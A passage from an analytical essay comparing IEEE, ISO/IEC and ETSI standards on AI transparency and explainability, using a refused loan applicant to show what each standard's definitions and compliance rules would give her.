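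Stopping at level 2 is harder to defend for the bear. It holds conversations, and an earlier assessment of its ethical risks found that a child might come to believe that it cares for them. Parents who wanted to know why it had said something would have only a manual and an online visual guide. Winfield and colleagues note that some explanations could reveal personal information about the child, which is a reason for caution, but they do not give this as their reason for stopping at level 2.

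The nextVac exercise is useful to people in the applicant's position because a company that fills in such a table has to say why it is leaving out the higher levels. A lender doing the same would have to write down why it gives refused applicants no reasons.

### Compliance at the lowest level

The definition of transparency includes causes, but the draft's compliance rule is lenient. A system complies if it reaches level 1 for any one of the five groups, so the lender could comply by publishing its leaflet, even if it turned down every request for reasons.

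A system might not even need the leaflet to earn level 1. RoboTED earns level 1 for the general public by announcing that it is a robot, and nextVac earns level 1 for lawyers with a certificate under ISO 9001, a general standard for quality management. The worked examples count both measures, although one could object that a measure with no information about causes does not meet the definition of transparency.

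Winfield and colleagues reply that saying only that a system complies would be misleading. They think the full assessment should be reported, including the transparency level for each group and the evidence for it. They accept that the bare minimum might be adequate for some limited and harmless uses. For all other uses, they expect an assessment of ethical risks to guide the choice of levels, and they expect safety-critical systems to generally need higher ones.

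This is a good answer for anyone who sees the full assessment. A regulator who read that a lender had reached only level 1 for users would know that the lender had not shown that it explains individual refusals, but an applicant who saw the word "compliant" on the lender's website would not know this. The risk assessment is also only a guide, so the compliance rule itself never requires a lender to go beyond level 1.

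The levels may also be hard to test. Soler Garrido and colleagues found that terms such as "detailed", "appropriate" and "accessible" needed sharper definitions for different assessors to reach the same result. Schor and colleagues surveyed 40 people who design or build algorithmic systems and interviewed 22 of them. They showed each interviewee one scenario from the standard and one of the first three user levels. Four interviewees thought the level was appropriate, about half thought so only under certain conditions, and seven did not. One engineer said he could not tell whether he had provided "accessible information", because the level did not specify who the users were or what they needed to know.

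Schor and colleagues interviewed few people, more than half of whom worked in France, and did not set out to judge the standard itself. Still, the engineer had difficulty with level 1 for users, which the drafters considered the easiest user level to reach. IEEE describes 7001 as an "umbrella" standard from which standards for particular fields may develop. A version for lending could specify what an applicant needs to know.

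### Later IEEE work on explainable AI

IEEE 7001 does not advise on how to build a "why" function. IEEE 2894-2024, a guide to an architectural framework for explainable AI, covers the methods. According to IEEE (2024), its scope includes a definition of explainable AI, the types of method and the situations each one suits, and ways to evaluate their performance. A lender aiming for level 3 could consult it when choosing how to generate its explanations.

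Another project, P2976, would set requirements that a method or system must meet "to be recognized as explainable", partially or fully, according to IEEE's *P2976 XAI*. IEEE authorised the project in *Standard for XAI* (2021) and expected a first ballot in January 2024. AI Standards Hub's *Standard for XAI*, last updated in July 2024, still classed the project as pre-draft. It gives the project's purpose as helping engineers design AI systems that are easier to export and import.

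Different IEEE societies sponsor the three documents, and P2976 does not appear to use "explainability" in the same sense as 7001. In 7001 the term depends on what non-experts can access, while the scope of P2976 applies it to methods, algorithms and systems without mentioning an audience. A lender's model might one day qualify as explainable under P2976 because specialists can analyse it, but still be at level 0 for users under 7001 if the lender tells its applicants nothing.

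## ISO/IEC 22989 and 12792: transparency as information about the system

ISO/IEC 22989 distinguishes transparency, which concerns the AI system, from explainability, which concerns the system's results. IEEE 7001 instead distinguishes them by audience. ISO/IEC 22989 is a free terminology standard (ISO/IEC, 2022), and later ISO/IEC standards on AI use its vocabulary. One of these is ISO/IEC 12792, a taxonomy of the information that an organisation might disclose about an AI system.

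### Two definitions in one vocabulary

Under 22989, a system is transparent if "appropriate information about the system is made available to relevant stakeholders". According to a note, this information can include the system's features, performance, limitations and components, the design goals, choices and assumptions behind it, its data sources and how people labelled the data. Disclosing some aspects of a system can, according to a second note, violate security, privacy or confidentiality requirements. The lender could publish its error rates, for example, but not the repayment histories of named borrowers.

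The standard defines explainability separately, as the property of an AI system to express the important factors influencing its results in a way that humans can understand. According to the note to this definition, an explanation should answer "Why?" without arguing that the system took the best course. The lender could tell the applicant that late payments lowered her score the most without defending the weight it gives them.

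| | Transparency of a system | Explainability |
|---|---|---|
| What people receive | Appropriate information | The important factors |
| What it concerns | The system | The system's results |
| Who supplies it | Not specified | The AI system |
| Who receives it | Relevant stakeholders | Humans |
| Condition | The information is available | Humans can understand it |

The last row matters to the applicant because a long technical file on the lender's website would count as available even if no applicant could follow it. According to AI Standards Hub, participants in a 2023 drafting workshop proposed that transparency should also require understandable information. Explainability does require understanding, but its definition refers only to "humans", so an explanation that only the lender's engineers could follow might qualify. That would not count as explainability under IEEE 7001.

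The definition of explainability is also odd because it requires the system itself to do the explaining. If a loan officer works out the table of contributions by hand, the applicant gets a good explanation, but the system has not expressed anything. It seems more sensible to count the officer's spreadsheet, or separate explanation software, as part of the system, but the definition leaves open whether they are.

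It is also unclear whether every counterfactual would qualify. The lender could truthfully tell the applicant that an income of 80 would have got her the loan, but income was the least important of the three factors, accounting for only a tenth of the gap between her score and the average. A general statement that late payments usually matter most might fit the definition better, even though it doesn't mention her case, because "results" need not mean one person's result.

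### Separate definitions that can still overlap

ISO/IEC (2022) gives explainability and transparency separate clauses in its chapter on trustworthiness, alongside robustness, reliability and predictability. The EU expert group instead made explainability one part of transparency. The two concepts could still overlap in the ISO/IEC standard, because "appropriate information about the system" is a broad phrase that could cover the factors behind a refusal.

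In *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues checked whether seven documents, including 22989, the EU group's guidelines and the AI Act, relate transparency to explaining particular outputs. Only IEEE 7000, a standard on ethical system design that is not specific to AI, did not mention this. The comparison is some evidence that readers of 22989 see a link between transparency and explainability. It cannot show how close the link is, because the only grades were "yes", "no" and "unclear". A document that makes explanation part of transparency could get the same grade as one that merely associates them.

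Genovesi and colleagues also found that 22989 was the only one of the seven documents that did not explicitly mention affected people who are not users as an audience for transparency. Their examples include job candidates whose applications recruiters rate with AI, and a loan applicant is in a similar position. 22989 includes her in its list of stakeholder roles as an "AI subject", but it leaves others to decide whether she is a "relevant" stakeholder and what information is "appropriate" for her. They also found no requirement in 22989 to tell people that a system uses AI.

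These definitions may change, since ISO lists two amendments to 22989 as in development.

### The four levels of ISO/IEC 12792

ISO/IEC published 12792 in November 2025, and CEN and CENELEC adopted it unchanged as a European standard. ISO/IEC (2025) restate the 22989 definition of transparency and sort the information it covers into four levels: context, system, model and dataset. The table gives some headings at each level, with entries the lender might write.

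| Level | Some of the headings | Possible entries for the loan system |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Labour practices; consumer needs; environmental context | The formula took over a task from loan officers; applicants need to know how to correct their data; running the formula uses very little energy |
| System | Intended purposes; functional limitations; precluded uses; logging and storing | For personal loans; unreliable for self-employed people with irregular incomes; not for mortgages; the lender stores each application's inputs, score, formula version and date |
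| Model | Type of technology used; features extracted from input data; algorithm used for processing; functional correctness | A linear formula; income, savings and late payments; a weighted sum that the software compares with 2.0; the share of approved borrowers who failed to repay |
| Dataset | Data provenance; data biases and limitations; data preparation performed; dataset maintenance | The lender's own past loans; no repayment data on refused applicants; staff removed duplicate records; a yearly update |

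Much of this would also fit in a model card or a datasheet. ISO/IEC 12792 adds the context level, and its system level has headings for the organisation's governance, risk management and quality management. Datasets have their own level because several systems may use the same dataset. If the lender also used its loan records to build a fraud detector, it could document the records once and refer to that documentation for both systems.

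The model level includes a heading for models in "evolutive" systems, whose behaviour can change without an explicit action from the developer. If the lender's software refitted the formula automatically every month, an entry under this heading could warn readers that the published weights might not be the ones used in an older refusal. If the formula changed only when an engineer refitted it, the system would not be evolutive, but the warning would be just as useful.

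The taxonomy is modular, so a company that builds on someone else's model can refer to the existing documentation and add its own. Suppose the lender buys a general credit-scoring model from a software company. It could refer to the seller's model-level documentation, then write its own system-level account of how it uses the model for personal loans. It may drop any of the seller's system-level information that it considers irrelevant, such as, in ISO/IEC's example, advice about uses of the model other than the new system's. That is reasonable, but the lender decides what is irrelevant. If the seller had warned against scoring self-employed people, the lender would need to keep that warning. If the lender left it out, an applicant who saw only the lender's documentation would not know.

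### How much the taxonomy asks for

The overview says that all four parts of the taxonomy "can be considered" for a given system. Under ISO/IEC's drafting rules, requirements use "shall", so this sentence doesn't oblige the lender to fill in anything. The standard describes the entries as useful in at least some cases, and a separate clause gives reasons for omitting them.

Some entries don't apply to every system. Language variety, for instance, is irrelevant to most image-recognition systems, and a new kind of system may have no alternative to compare it with. Other entries may apply but be unsuitable for disclosure. ISO/IEC's examples include source code with proprietary parts, the funder of a dataset when a contract forbids naming them, and data labellers' pay when revealing it would harm their privacy.

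An organisation can also weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each entry to find the right level of transparency for its own use. This gives the lender considerable freedom. It might decide that publishing the weights would help its competitors much more than applicants. The clause asks organisations to consider harm to individuals and society, but its examples are of harm from disclosure, and a refused applicant is more likely to be harmed by a lack of disclosure.

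The ISO/IEC (2024) draft had no separate clause on these limits. Its overview went straight from the structure of the taxonomy to the concept of transparency.

Serwano's *BS EN ISO/IEC 12792*, written for the British standards body BSI, describes the draft standard as a starting point for further work on AI transparency. One of the standard's stated objectives is to serve as a basis for standards on particular technologies, industries or regions. A lending standard built on 12792 could make some of the entries compulsory and specify which of them applicants must see.

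### The entries closest to an explanation

No clause heading in the contents list of ISO/IEC (2025), or in the 2024 draft, includes the word "explainability" or "explanation". ISO/IEC cover explainability in a separate technical specification, TS 6254, which has its own definition of the term. Four headings in 12792 are nevertheless closely related to explainability.

"Features extracted from input data" comes closest to the 22989 definition of explainability, since features are the factors that can influence a result. For the loan formula, the entry would be "income, savings, late payments". It would not show which of the three mattered most, and neither would the list of factors that the Council of Europe's drafters suggested.

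She could learn much more or almost nothing from the next heading, "Algorithm used for processing", depending on how detailed the entry is. An entry reading "a weighted sum of three features, compared with a threshold" describes the algorithm correctly without giving the weights. If the entry also gave the weights and the value of the threshold, she could work out the reasons for her refusal herself.

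12792 covers the release of source code under "Access to internal elements". An entry there might determine whether a specialist outside the lender could produce an independent explanation.

Finally, "Logging and storing" comes under the overview of the system's technical characteristics. The lender would naturally describe here what it logs and for how long. This would tell the applicant that a record of her application exists, but she would have to ask for the record itself.

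All four levels (the setting, the system, the model and the data) describe something that stays the same from one applicant to the next, and none covers the individual output. The lender could state under "Capabilities" that its system lists the three largest contributions to each score, but this would document an explanation feature without explaining any applicant's score. The headings are limited evidence, because the text under "Consumer needs" or "Human factors" could well discuss explanations even though the contents list does not mention them.

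Clause 5.4 of ISO/IEC 12792, "Concept of transparency", is the most likely to settle how transparency relates to explainability, but the free preview ends partway through it (ISO/IEC, 2025). Its opening lines distinguish the transparency of a system from the transparency of an organisation and do not mention explanation. Organisational transparency concerns how an organisation communicates its activities and decisions, and 12792 covers it only where the organisation's principles and processes affect the AI system. The rest of the clause may compare transparency with explainability, because according to an earlier sentence the overview describes transparency in relation to other characteristics of trustworthiness, and explainability is one of these in 22989.

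Refusing the applicant a loan is a decision by the lender, as an organisation, as well as an output of its software system. Telling her why could therefore be a matter of organisational transparency, which 12792 treats as secondary.

### The quality model and the management system

ISO/IEC 25059 applies the SQuaRE series, a family of standards on software quality, to AI. It lists characteristics that a buyer can specify and an evaluator can measure. The draft second edition (ISO/IEC, 2025), on which voting closed in March 2026, defines transparency as the "degree to which appropriate information about the AI system is communicated to relevant stakeholders". This changes the 22989 definition in two ways. The word "degree" means that a lender can be more or less transparent, and "communicated" suggests that leaving a file on a website might not be enough.

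The draft places transparency under interaction capability, alongside qualities such as learnability and user assistance. It also gives transparency a clause in a second model, which covers quality when people use the system. Neither model includes explainability as a characteristic, but the word appears in a note on reducing societal and ethical risks, which lists "transparency and explainability" as one item alongside fairness, privacy and accountability. The contents list of the current edition, which ISO/IEC (2024) issued in Europe, also has two clauses on transparency and no heading for explainability.

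A lender that wanted to specify explanations in a contract would therefore have no separate quality to cite from 25059. It might be able to cite transparency instead, because the current edition describes that property in terms close to explanation. According to the description quoted in arc42's *Transparency*, an entry in an online reference work on software quality, a transparent AI system documents, logs or displays its internal processes so that people can track the data at each step and the rules and decisions applied.

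For the loan formula, such a log would show 2.0 for income, 0.4 for savings and −1.6 for late payments, adding up to 0.8. Comparing these figures with the average applicant's would give the table of contributions. Logging each step is a good way to explain a system this simple, but not a large neural network.

The draft also defines traceability, for AI services, as the degree to which outcomes can be traced to or from users' needs. The EU expert group used the word to mean keeping records of data and decisions. A lender with excellent logs could do well on traceability in the EU sense while offering a service that has little to do with what its users need.

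ISO/IEC 42001 applies to an organisation's processes for managing AI rather than to the properties of one system. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025), a proposal for governing AI, describes the standard as promoting transparency through structured documentation, model cards and "explainability records" that help auditors and overseers. On that account, explanation under 42001 is one kind of record that supports transparency. This is closer to the EU group's arrangement than to the separate definitions in 22989.

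Aviso Consultancy's guide for companies, *Information for interested parties*, describes a control under which an organisation reports information, which can include technical documentation of the system, to parties such as customers or regulators. Both accounts are second-hand, and neither describes a duty to give reasons to the person a decision affects. A lender could keep detailed explainability records for its auditor without ever sending any to an applicant.

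### What the refused applicant would receive

ISO/IEC 12792 does not guarantee the loan applicant anything. Its introduction lists customers, users, society and regulators among the stakeholders who should benefit. But its two worked examples are a customer deciding whether a system suits their situation and an auditor checking whether it meets requirements. If the lender bought its software, the lender would be the customer in the first example.

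If, however, the lender filled in the whole taxonomy and published it, the applicant would learn what the formula is for, which three features it uses, where the past loans came from, how often the formula is wrong and who in the company is responsible for it. She would learn why it had turned her down only if the entries also included the weights and the threshold, and the formula was simple enough to work through by hand.

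The description could still help her challenge the refusal. If she is self-employed and her income varies from year to year, she could learn from the entry on functional limitations that the lender knew its scores were unreliable for people like her. She could then ask for a loan officer to review her application. She could not have made that argument from even an accurate letter explaining that savings of 16,000 would have been enough.

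## ISO/IEC TS 6254: explainability as the reasons for behaviour

ISO/IEC's subcommittee on AI, SC 42, prepared both 12792 and a separate technical specification on explanation, TS 6254. A lender could fill in every entry of 12792 and still not know how to find out why its neural network had refused someone a loan. According to AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC CD TS 6254*, the original case for TS 6254 was that companies and researchers were developing many methods for explaining machine-learning models, and people choosing between them needed guidance on what each method could do.

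By the time the specification came out in September 2025, its introduction included a further reason. ISO/IEC (2025) write that the field has "a certain terminological inconsistency", because people discuss the same methods under the names "explainability", "interpretability" and sometimes "transparency". ISO/IEC therefore adopt "explainability" as an umbrella term and list methods that organisations can use to comply with a regulation, whichever of these words it uses. They accept that some people call the same concept "interpretability" and use "explainability" differently, but they do not distinguish between the two.

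According to the overview, explainability in ISO/IEC TS 6254 "does not include transparency or AI literacy". BSI, the British standards body, nevertheless launched the specification as a transparency document. Its *Global guidance set to drive trust and transparency in AI decision-making* (2025) calls the specification *Making AI Systems Decision-Making Transparent* and describes it as a framework for embedding transparency into AI systems.

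### Two definitions from a workshop

The project began in February 2021. In January 2023, when the text was still an early draft, the UK's AI Standards Hub held a workshop on it and on 12792 at the Alan Turing Institute. Adam Leon Smith and Lauriane Aufrant, two of the experts involved in the drafting, led the session. According to the Hub's *Event review*, the 21 participants came from companies, government and regulators, civil society and universities, and spent most of their time on definitions.

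AI Standards Hub's *Output from workshop on ISO/IEC standards for AI transparency and explainability* contains two definitions of explainability. The one labelled "policy" was the ability to give stakeholders "concise, accessible, sufficient and useful explanatory information beyond the AI system's results". According to a note, this could include the reasons for a model's behaviour, but also documentation of how developers built the system, a statement of its limitations, or basic training in algorithms for non-specialists. A lender could have satisfied much of this definition by providing a model card and a short online course.

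The definition labelled "algorithms" described explainability as a system's capability to "correctly produce the reasons for its own behavior in a timely manner". The reasons had to let people check whether the system was working as it should, and show how different inputs could lead to different outcomes. The applicant would have needed something like the table of contributions together with a counterfactual, as a model card would not have been enough.

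One participant on the Hub's forum objected that the labels were narrow, did not remember the group discussing them much, and asked why transparency and interpretability had no "policy" definition. Smith promised to raise the word "policy" with ISO/IEC. The committee draft followed in June 2023, and ISO/IEC registered a final text for approval in October 2024.

The published specification has one definition. A system is explainable if it lets "a given human audience" comprehend the reasons for its behaviour.

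| | Workshop, "policy" | Workshop, "algorithms" | Published in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people get | Explanatory information | Reasons for behaviour | Reasons for behaviour |
| Documentation of development and limits | Counts | Does not count | Does not count |
| Who supplies it | Not specified | The system itself | Not specified |
| Must it be correct? | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |
| Must people understand it? | It must be accessible and useful | It must allow scrutiny | Yes, for a given audience |

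Like the "algorithms" version, the published definition is about reasons. The "policy" version also included documentation, which now belongs to transparency, and training for non-specialists, which now belongs to AI literacy. The published definition's emphasis on comprehension resembles a third workshop definition, which described interpretability as how easily a stakeholder can comprehend a system's objective, the reasons for its behaviour and whether it is working as expected.

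The published definition does not specify who or what must supply the explanation. It therefore avoids a difficulty in ISO/IEC 22989, which requires the system itself to express the factors behind its results. Under the published definition, a loan officer's hand-made table of contributions can count as an explanation, as can a chart from which the officer draws his own conclusions. Leue and colleagues propose a definition that similarly allows one system to explain another.

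The words "correctly" and "in a timely manner" no longer appear. The phrase "a given human audience" also lets the lender decide who has to understand. If its engineers can comprehend why the network refuses people, the system is explainable to engineers, whether or not the applicant can understand it. A lender that advertises its system as explainable therefore tells the applicant very little unless it also says to whom the system is explainable.

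### What there is to explain

ISO/IEC define "behaviour" as any observable effect of the process by which a system decides. That includes one decision, a relationship among several decisions, and a statistical property of all of them. The applicant is therefore asking for the reasons for behaviour if she asks why the lender refused her, or why it refused her but approved her neighbour, who has the same income and late payments. So is a regulator who asks why the lender refuses self-employed people more often than employees.

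Explanations can likewise concern a decision or a whole system. ISO/IEC TS 6254 gives a list of the features that determine a model's outputs as an example of a global explanation. For the loan formula, that list would be "income, savings, late payments", which the lender would also write under "Features extracted from input data" in 12792. The same list could therefore be documentation under 12792 and an explanation under TS 6254. TS 6254 clearly excludes transparency from its scope, but this does not separate all transparency information from explanations.

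### Closed boxes and opaque boxes

People call a system a "black box" when they cannot access its internals, or when they can but do not understand them. ISO/IEC TS 6254 uses a separate term for each case. A closed box is a system or model from which software can obtain only the outputs. An opaque box lacks intrinsic interpretability, meaning that its structure or content does not hold its criteria and decision process in an intelligible form. A note adds that millions of parameters are not usually intelligible.

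Under these definitions, which are the same in the published text as in the March 2025 draft, a system can be closed, opaque, both or neither. The draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) labels the first meaning "access" and the second "explainability".

| | The lender keeps the model secret | The lender publishes the model |
|---|---|---|
| Three-weight formula | Closed | Neither closed nor opaque |
| Large neural network | Closed and opaque | Opaque |

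The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. A lender can open a closed box by publishing the model or letting an auditor examine it. An opaque box remains opaque after publication, so the lender has to apply post-hoc explanation methods or replace the network with an interpretable model. If an applicant demands "transparency" from a lender that has published its network, she may get access to the model when she wanted the reason for its decision.

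### Rationales and justifications

ISO/IEC TS 6254 recognises two kinds of reason for a system's behaviour. A rationale is the information, or analysis of that information, that a system bases its decisions on. For a single decision, the rationale names at least one cause that influenced how the system decided. A justification is enough information to choose that decision from the possible ones, with no assumption about which causes affected the process. An explanation is a rationale or justification expressed in a way that humans can understand.

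Suppose the lender switches to a neural network that also uses postcodes, and the network refuses the applicant because of her postcode. The lender also has an old rule that its loan officers must refuse anyone with two late payments and savings below 5,000. She has two late payments and savings of 4,000, so the rule is sufficient grounds for refusing her. If the lender cites the rule in its letter, it gives her a justification, whereas if it writes that her postcode lowered her score, it gives her a rationale. Both letters contain explanations as ISO/IEC define the word, although the first does not identify what caused the network's decision.

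She would act differently on each letter. After the first, she might save another 3,000, wait for the late payments to drop off her record, apply again, and be refused again because she still lives in the same place. After the second, she could ask why the lender uses postcodes at all, and whether they stand in for ethnicity.

Justifications arguably count as explanations too. In one ISO/IEC scenario, a doctor considers overruling an automated diagnosis because it is atypical. Seeing features of the scan that support the diagnosis would help her decide, even if the software relied on different ones, because she can check them herself. She needs to know whether the diagnosis is right, which may matter more than how the software reached it.

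But ISO/IEC also name three objectives that explainability can serve: finding the causes of an incorrect decision, ensuring that a system made a decision for the right reasons, and strengthening confidence in the system. The first two require a rationale. A justification can achieve the third even when the confidence is undeserved, as it would be if the applicant believed the letter about late payments. In the early statement of purpose, the overall goal of explainability was to improve trustworthiness. In the published introduction, it is to evaluate trustworthiness. This is a better goal because an honest explanation may show that a system does not deserve trust, though a justification is little use for evaluating that.

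ISO/IEC 22989 defines explainability by the important factors that influence a system's results, which seems to cover only a rationale. ISO/IEC TS 6254, the later document, is therefore broader on this point. Leue and colleagues instead propose narrowing the definition by making the correctness of explanations part of it.

ISO/IEC's term "behavioural accuracy" could help expose a bad explanation. It means how well the outcomes an explanation leads to match the system's actual decisions. The explanation "we refuse people with two late payments" predicts a refusal for the neighbour, but under the original formula the lender approved him because he had more savings. A few cases like his would show that the explanation is incomplete.

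The measure is less able to detect a well-chosen justification. If most people with two late payments live in the postcodes that the network marks down, the lender's old rule will match nearly all of the network's decisions but identify the wrong cause. Changing one input at a time and rerunning the network is a better check, because it would show that her postcode affects the decision and her late payments do not.

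A related term is simulatability, people's ability to apply the criteria in their heads and obtain the output. The applicant can do this with three weights and a threshold. On the AI Standards Hub's forum, one contributor wanted this to be the test of interpretability, so that a model would qualify only if experts could predict its outputs fairly easily. Smith doubted that this would hold in every case. In the published text, simulatability is a separate property and not a condition of explainability.

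### Explaining to a loan applicant

ISO/IEC TS 6254 discusses how an explanation should suit the person receiving it, with "an end user applying for a loan" as one example. Explanations of a system's inner workings are useful to a developer because she can change the system. A loan applicant may find them incomprehensible, and an explanation based on aspects of the input that she can understand and control is more useful to her. Since an output often depends on several inputs, the explanation can focus on the ones she can change.

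For the refused applicant, this would mean telling her about her savings. Her late payments counted most against her, but she cannot undo them, and she might be able to save another 12,000. The explanation would leave out the biggest factor, but everything in it would be true, and she could reasonably prefer it.

ISO/IEC then go further, allowing an explanation to "optimize for comprehension (and control) over faithfulness" to the system's inner workings. A lender describing a neural network in a letter has to leave out some detail, and the sentence may be meant only to permit that. But it could also be read as letting the lender give an explanation that is easy to understand but wrong about the network. IEEE 7001 guards against this by requiring information to be truthful, and the workshop's "algorithms" definition did so with the word "correctly". ISO/IEC's definition of explainability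 has no equivalent requirement.

The loan officer has different interests. He counts as an AI user, and ISO/IEC note that AI users often want to be able to justify to other people the actions they take based on the system's decisions. A justification would help him when he talks to the applicant, but she wants to know whether she can get the decision changed. A lender that buys explanation software for its officers may end up with explanations that are more useful for defending refusals than for contesting them.

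### Choosing a method

Most of the specification classifies explanation methods. It starts from what the audience needs, including its level of expertise, how much of the system the explanation should cover, and how complete and deep it should be. It then lists the forms an explanation can take: numbers, visuals, text, structured formats, examples and interactive tools. The applicant would probably want a short text about one decision, while an auditor might prefer figures about the whole model.

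ISO/IEC group the technical approaches into four families. The examples in the last column apply them to the lender.

| Approach | Some of the methods listed | What the lender might do |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical analysis | Fine-grained evaluation; error analysis; ablation | Measure errors separately for self-employed applicants, or refit the model without savings and see which decisions change |
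| Post-hoc interpretation | Local and global methods | Search for a counterfactual for one refusal, or estimate which inputs matter most across all applications |
| Inherently interpretable components | Legible models; meaningful models; models with explicit knowledge | Use the three-weight formula |
| Architecture- and task-driven methods | Multi-step processing; rich outputs; rationale generation as an auxiliary output | Have the system rate repayment history and ability to pay separately before it decides, or write a reason next to each decision |

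Empirical analysis again brings explainability close to documentation. Error rates for separate groups are the core of a model card, but they can also serve as a method of explainability, because a pattern in the errors is part of a system's behaviour. ISO/IEC TS 6254 excludes descriptions of general data-analysis tools and fairness frameworks from its scope, while acknowledging that these can help people understand a system.

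In the last family, the system writes a reason next to each decision. This gives the applicant an immediate answer in plain language, but the system could write "two late payments" regardless of what led to the refusal. The lender would have to test whether the stated reason led to the decision before presenting it as the rationale.

The life-cycle clause covers explainability from a system's inception to its retirement, including developing, evaluating and deploying an "explainability component". This suggests a lender should plan for explanations before it chooses a model, because it may have only post-hoc methods left if it waits until applicants complain.

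### Transparency as access

The classification includes "transparency requirements" as one of three technical constraints on a method, along with how generic the method is (how widely it can be applied) and what kind of display it needs. In this context, transparency is best understood as the access to a system that a method needs to work.

Methods differ greatly in the access they need. A counterfactual search needs only the ability to submit inputs and see the model's outputs. Methods that work backwards through a neural network's layers to find the influential inputs need its weights. Refitting the model without savings as an input requires the training data as well. An outside auditor whom the lender allows only to submit test applications can therefore run a counterfactual search but can't use the other methods.

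Here, transparency is something a person needs before they can produce an explanation. In the EU expert group's guidelines, by contrast, explainability is one part of transparency. The specification's own list of terms gives another meaning, defining transparency as the communication of appropriate information about a system to relevant stakeholders. For example, a lender could satisfy every method's requirements by giving an auditor full access to its network, without communicating anything to its applicants.

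In its overview, ISO/IEC TS 6254 sets the main boundaries of explainability to include some analysis and visualisation methods, as well as explanations that the system itself gives. The term covers what others call interpretability, but not transparency or AI literacy. ISO/IEC acknowledge that this is wider than some existing uses of the word and narrower than others. They refer readers to Annex A, on the extent of explainability and its interaction with related concepts, for the exact technical scope.

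### How explanations can mislead

Annex C covers concerns and limitations. The March 2025 draft sorts them into four groups: human cognitive biases, excessive persuasion, security and privacy, and the communication of explanations.

The biases include confirmation bias, over-interpretation and misinterpretation. An applicant who already believes that the bank is biased against self-employed people may take an explanation as confirmation even if it never mentions employment. Another might read "savings of 16,000 would have been enough" as a promise, although the lender may change its formula before she applies again. The list also includes "abhor a vacuum", which seems to refer to people's habit of filling gaps in an explanation with their own guesses.

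Excessive persuasion is the most serious of these concerns for a system that may offer justifications. A fluent letter with plausible grounds could convince the applicant that the bank's refusal was fair and discourage her from contesting it. The draft has a separate entry on how persuasion interacts with the audience's expertise. An applicant without expertise who has only the bank's letter has few ways to check it, while an expert could ask to run the network on altered inputs.

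The communication group includes ease of use and information overload. A lender could correctly tell an applicant how much each of forty inputs contributed to its decision without helping her understand it. Detailed explanations can also compromise security and privacy by revealing a secret model or another customer's data. The lender therefore has reasons both to shorten its explanations and to make them vaguer, but only shortening them is likely to benefit the applicant.

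### What the refused applicant would receive

ISO/IEC present the specification as guidance on methods, so it does not entitle credit applicants to anything. BSI expects it to make credit decisions clearer, but that depends on lenders choosing to use it for that purpose.

A lender that followed the guidance would treat her as a separate audience. She would get a short text about her own application, focused on what she could change, and perhaps an interactive tool for trying out other figures. She might not learn where the training data came from, who checked the formula or whether it suits self-employed people, because ISO/IEC cover documentation in 12792 instead.

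A less willing lender could send her only the list of features, which is a global explanation, or only a justification for the refusal, and still meet ISO/IEC's definition of an explanation. The definition does not require the lender to say which kind of reason it is giving. She could ask whether the grounds in the letter affected the system's decision, and how the lender knows.

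## ETSI TS 104 224: documentation as a form of explanation

ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, published *Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (TS 104 224) in March 2025. This technical specification sets out steps for people who design and implement AI platforms. It treats documents that describe how developers built a system, or where it works badly, as one of two forms of explanation. ISO/IEC TS 6254, published six months later, does not count such descriptions towards explainability.

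ETSI's committee on securing AI wrote TS 104 224, and the committee's security background shows in one purpose it gives for explicability. Records should make it impossible to deny that a system's AI components took part in an action. For the lender, this would mean keeping evidence that its formula, and not a loan officer, had refused the applicant. ETSI wants this evidence to explain actions, whereas security engineers use a similar property, called non-repudiation, to settle disputes.

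Much of the wording of TS 104 224 comes from an ETSI group report, *Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (2023), which contained only advice. The 2025 version added mandatory elements, a list of what logs should contain, and templates. ETSI (2025), comparing its AI work with the EU's AI Act, notes that the committee wrote none of its standards in response to the Commission's request for standards under the Act. TS 104 224 is not a harmonised standard, so a lender that follows it gains no presumption of conformity with the Act.

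### Accounted for or understood

ETSI defines transparency as the property of an action that is open to inspection "with no hidden properties", and explicability as the property of an action that can be "accounted for or understood". Very crudely, explicability means "show your working". ETSI (2023) used nearly the same phrase when it announced the earlier report, and described transparency as "open to examination".

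Because of the word "or" in the definition of explicability, documents and logs can count as explicability. A lender could account for a refusal by producing the figures it used, the version of the model and the name of the person responsible, even if nobody understood why its neural network had produced that result.

ETSI's definition of transparency looks stricter than the one in ISO/IEC 22989, which requires only "appropriate information". But ETSI adds in a note that it does not intend its requirements to affect the protection of intellectual property. A lender that kept its weights as a trade secret could cite this note, although an action that depends on secret weights would still seem to have hidden properties.

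ETSI also has to set aside an older use of "transparent". In computer science, a process can be transparent when it runs without the user noticing. Scoring software that ran unnoticed behind the lender's web form would be transparent in that sense, even though the applicant might never find out about it.

ETSI is less clear about how "explicability" relates to "explainability". It says the terms are interchangeable and prefers "explicability" as the more common word in UK English. Yet its list of terms defines them separately, using the ISO/IEC 22989 definition of explainability, under which a system must express the important factors behind its results. In a January 2025 problem statement, ETSI (2025) calls explicability the general case and explainability the case specific to AI. If the lender treated the words as interchangeable, it could advertise its system as "explainable" because it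 was documented, while a reader who knew the ISO/IEC definition would expect the system to give reasons for its results.

### Static explicability

Static explicability depends on documentation meant to give a layperson (someone who is not a professional programmer or system analyst) a reasonable understanding of the main data flows and processing steps.

ETSI illustrates static explicability with a camera that watches a suburban garden at night. The designers train the system on images labelled "Cat", "Dog", "Fox" and "Badger", so that it can record, for example, that a badger crossed the lawn at a certain time. A layperson can understand what the camera is for and where its training data came from. They can also test it by walking a dog past it, or by checking that it doesn't identify a deer as one of the four animals. If the designers later add gait analysis, because dogs and cats move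 differently, they have to keep the system statically explicable, which in practice means updating the documents.

The table lists the elements that the documentation should contain, with entries that the designers of the camera and the lender might write.

| Element | Status | Garden camera | Loan formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the system and role of the AI | Mandatory | To record which animals cross the garden; the AI identifies the species | To decide on personal loans; the AI scores each application |
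| Source of the data and how the designers verify it | Mandatory | A set of labelled images from a named supplier | The lender's past loans, checked against its accounts |
| Purpose of the data | Mandatory | Images of dogs train the system to recognise dogs | Past repayments determine the three weights |
| Methods for judging data quality | Strongly recommended | A check that the images include animals in poor light | A check for groups missing from the past loans |
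| Liable party | Mandatory | The company that corrects wrong labels | The department that corrects wrong records |

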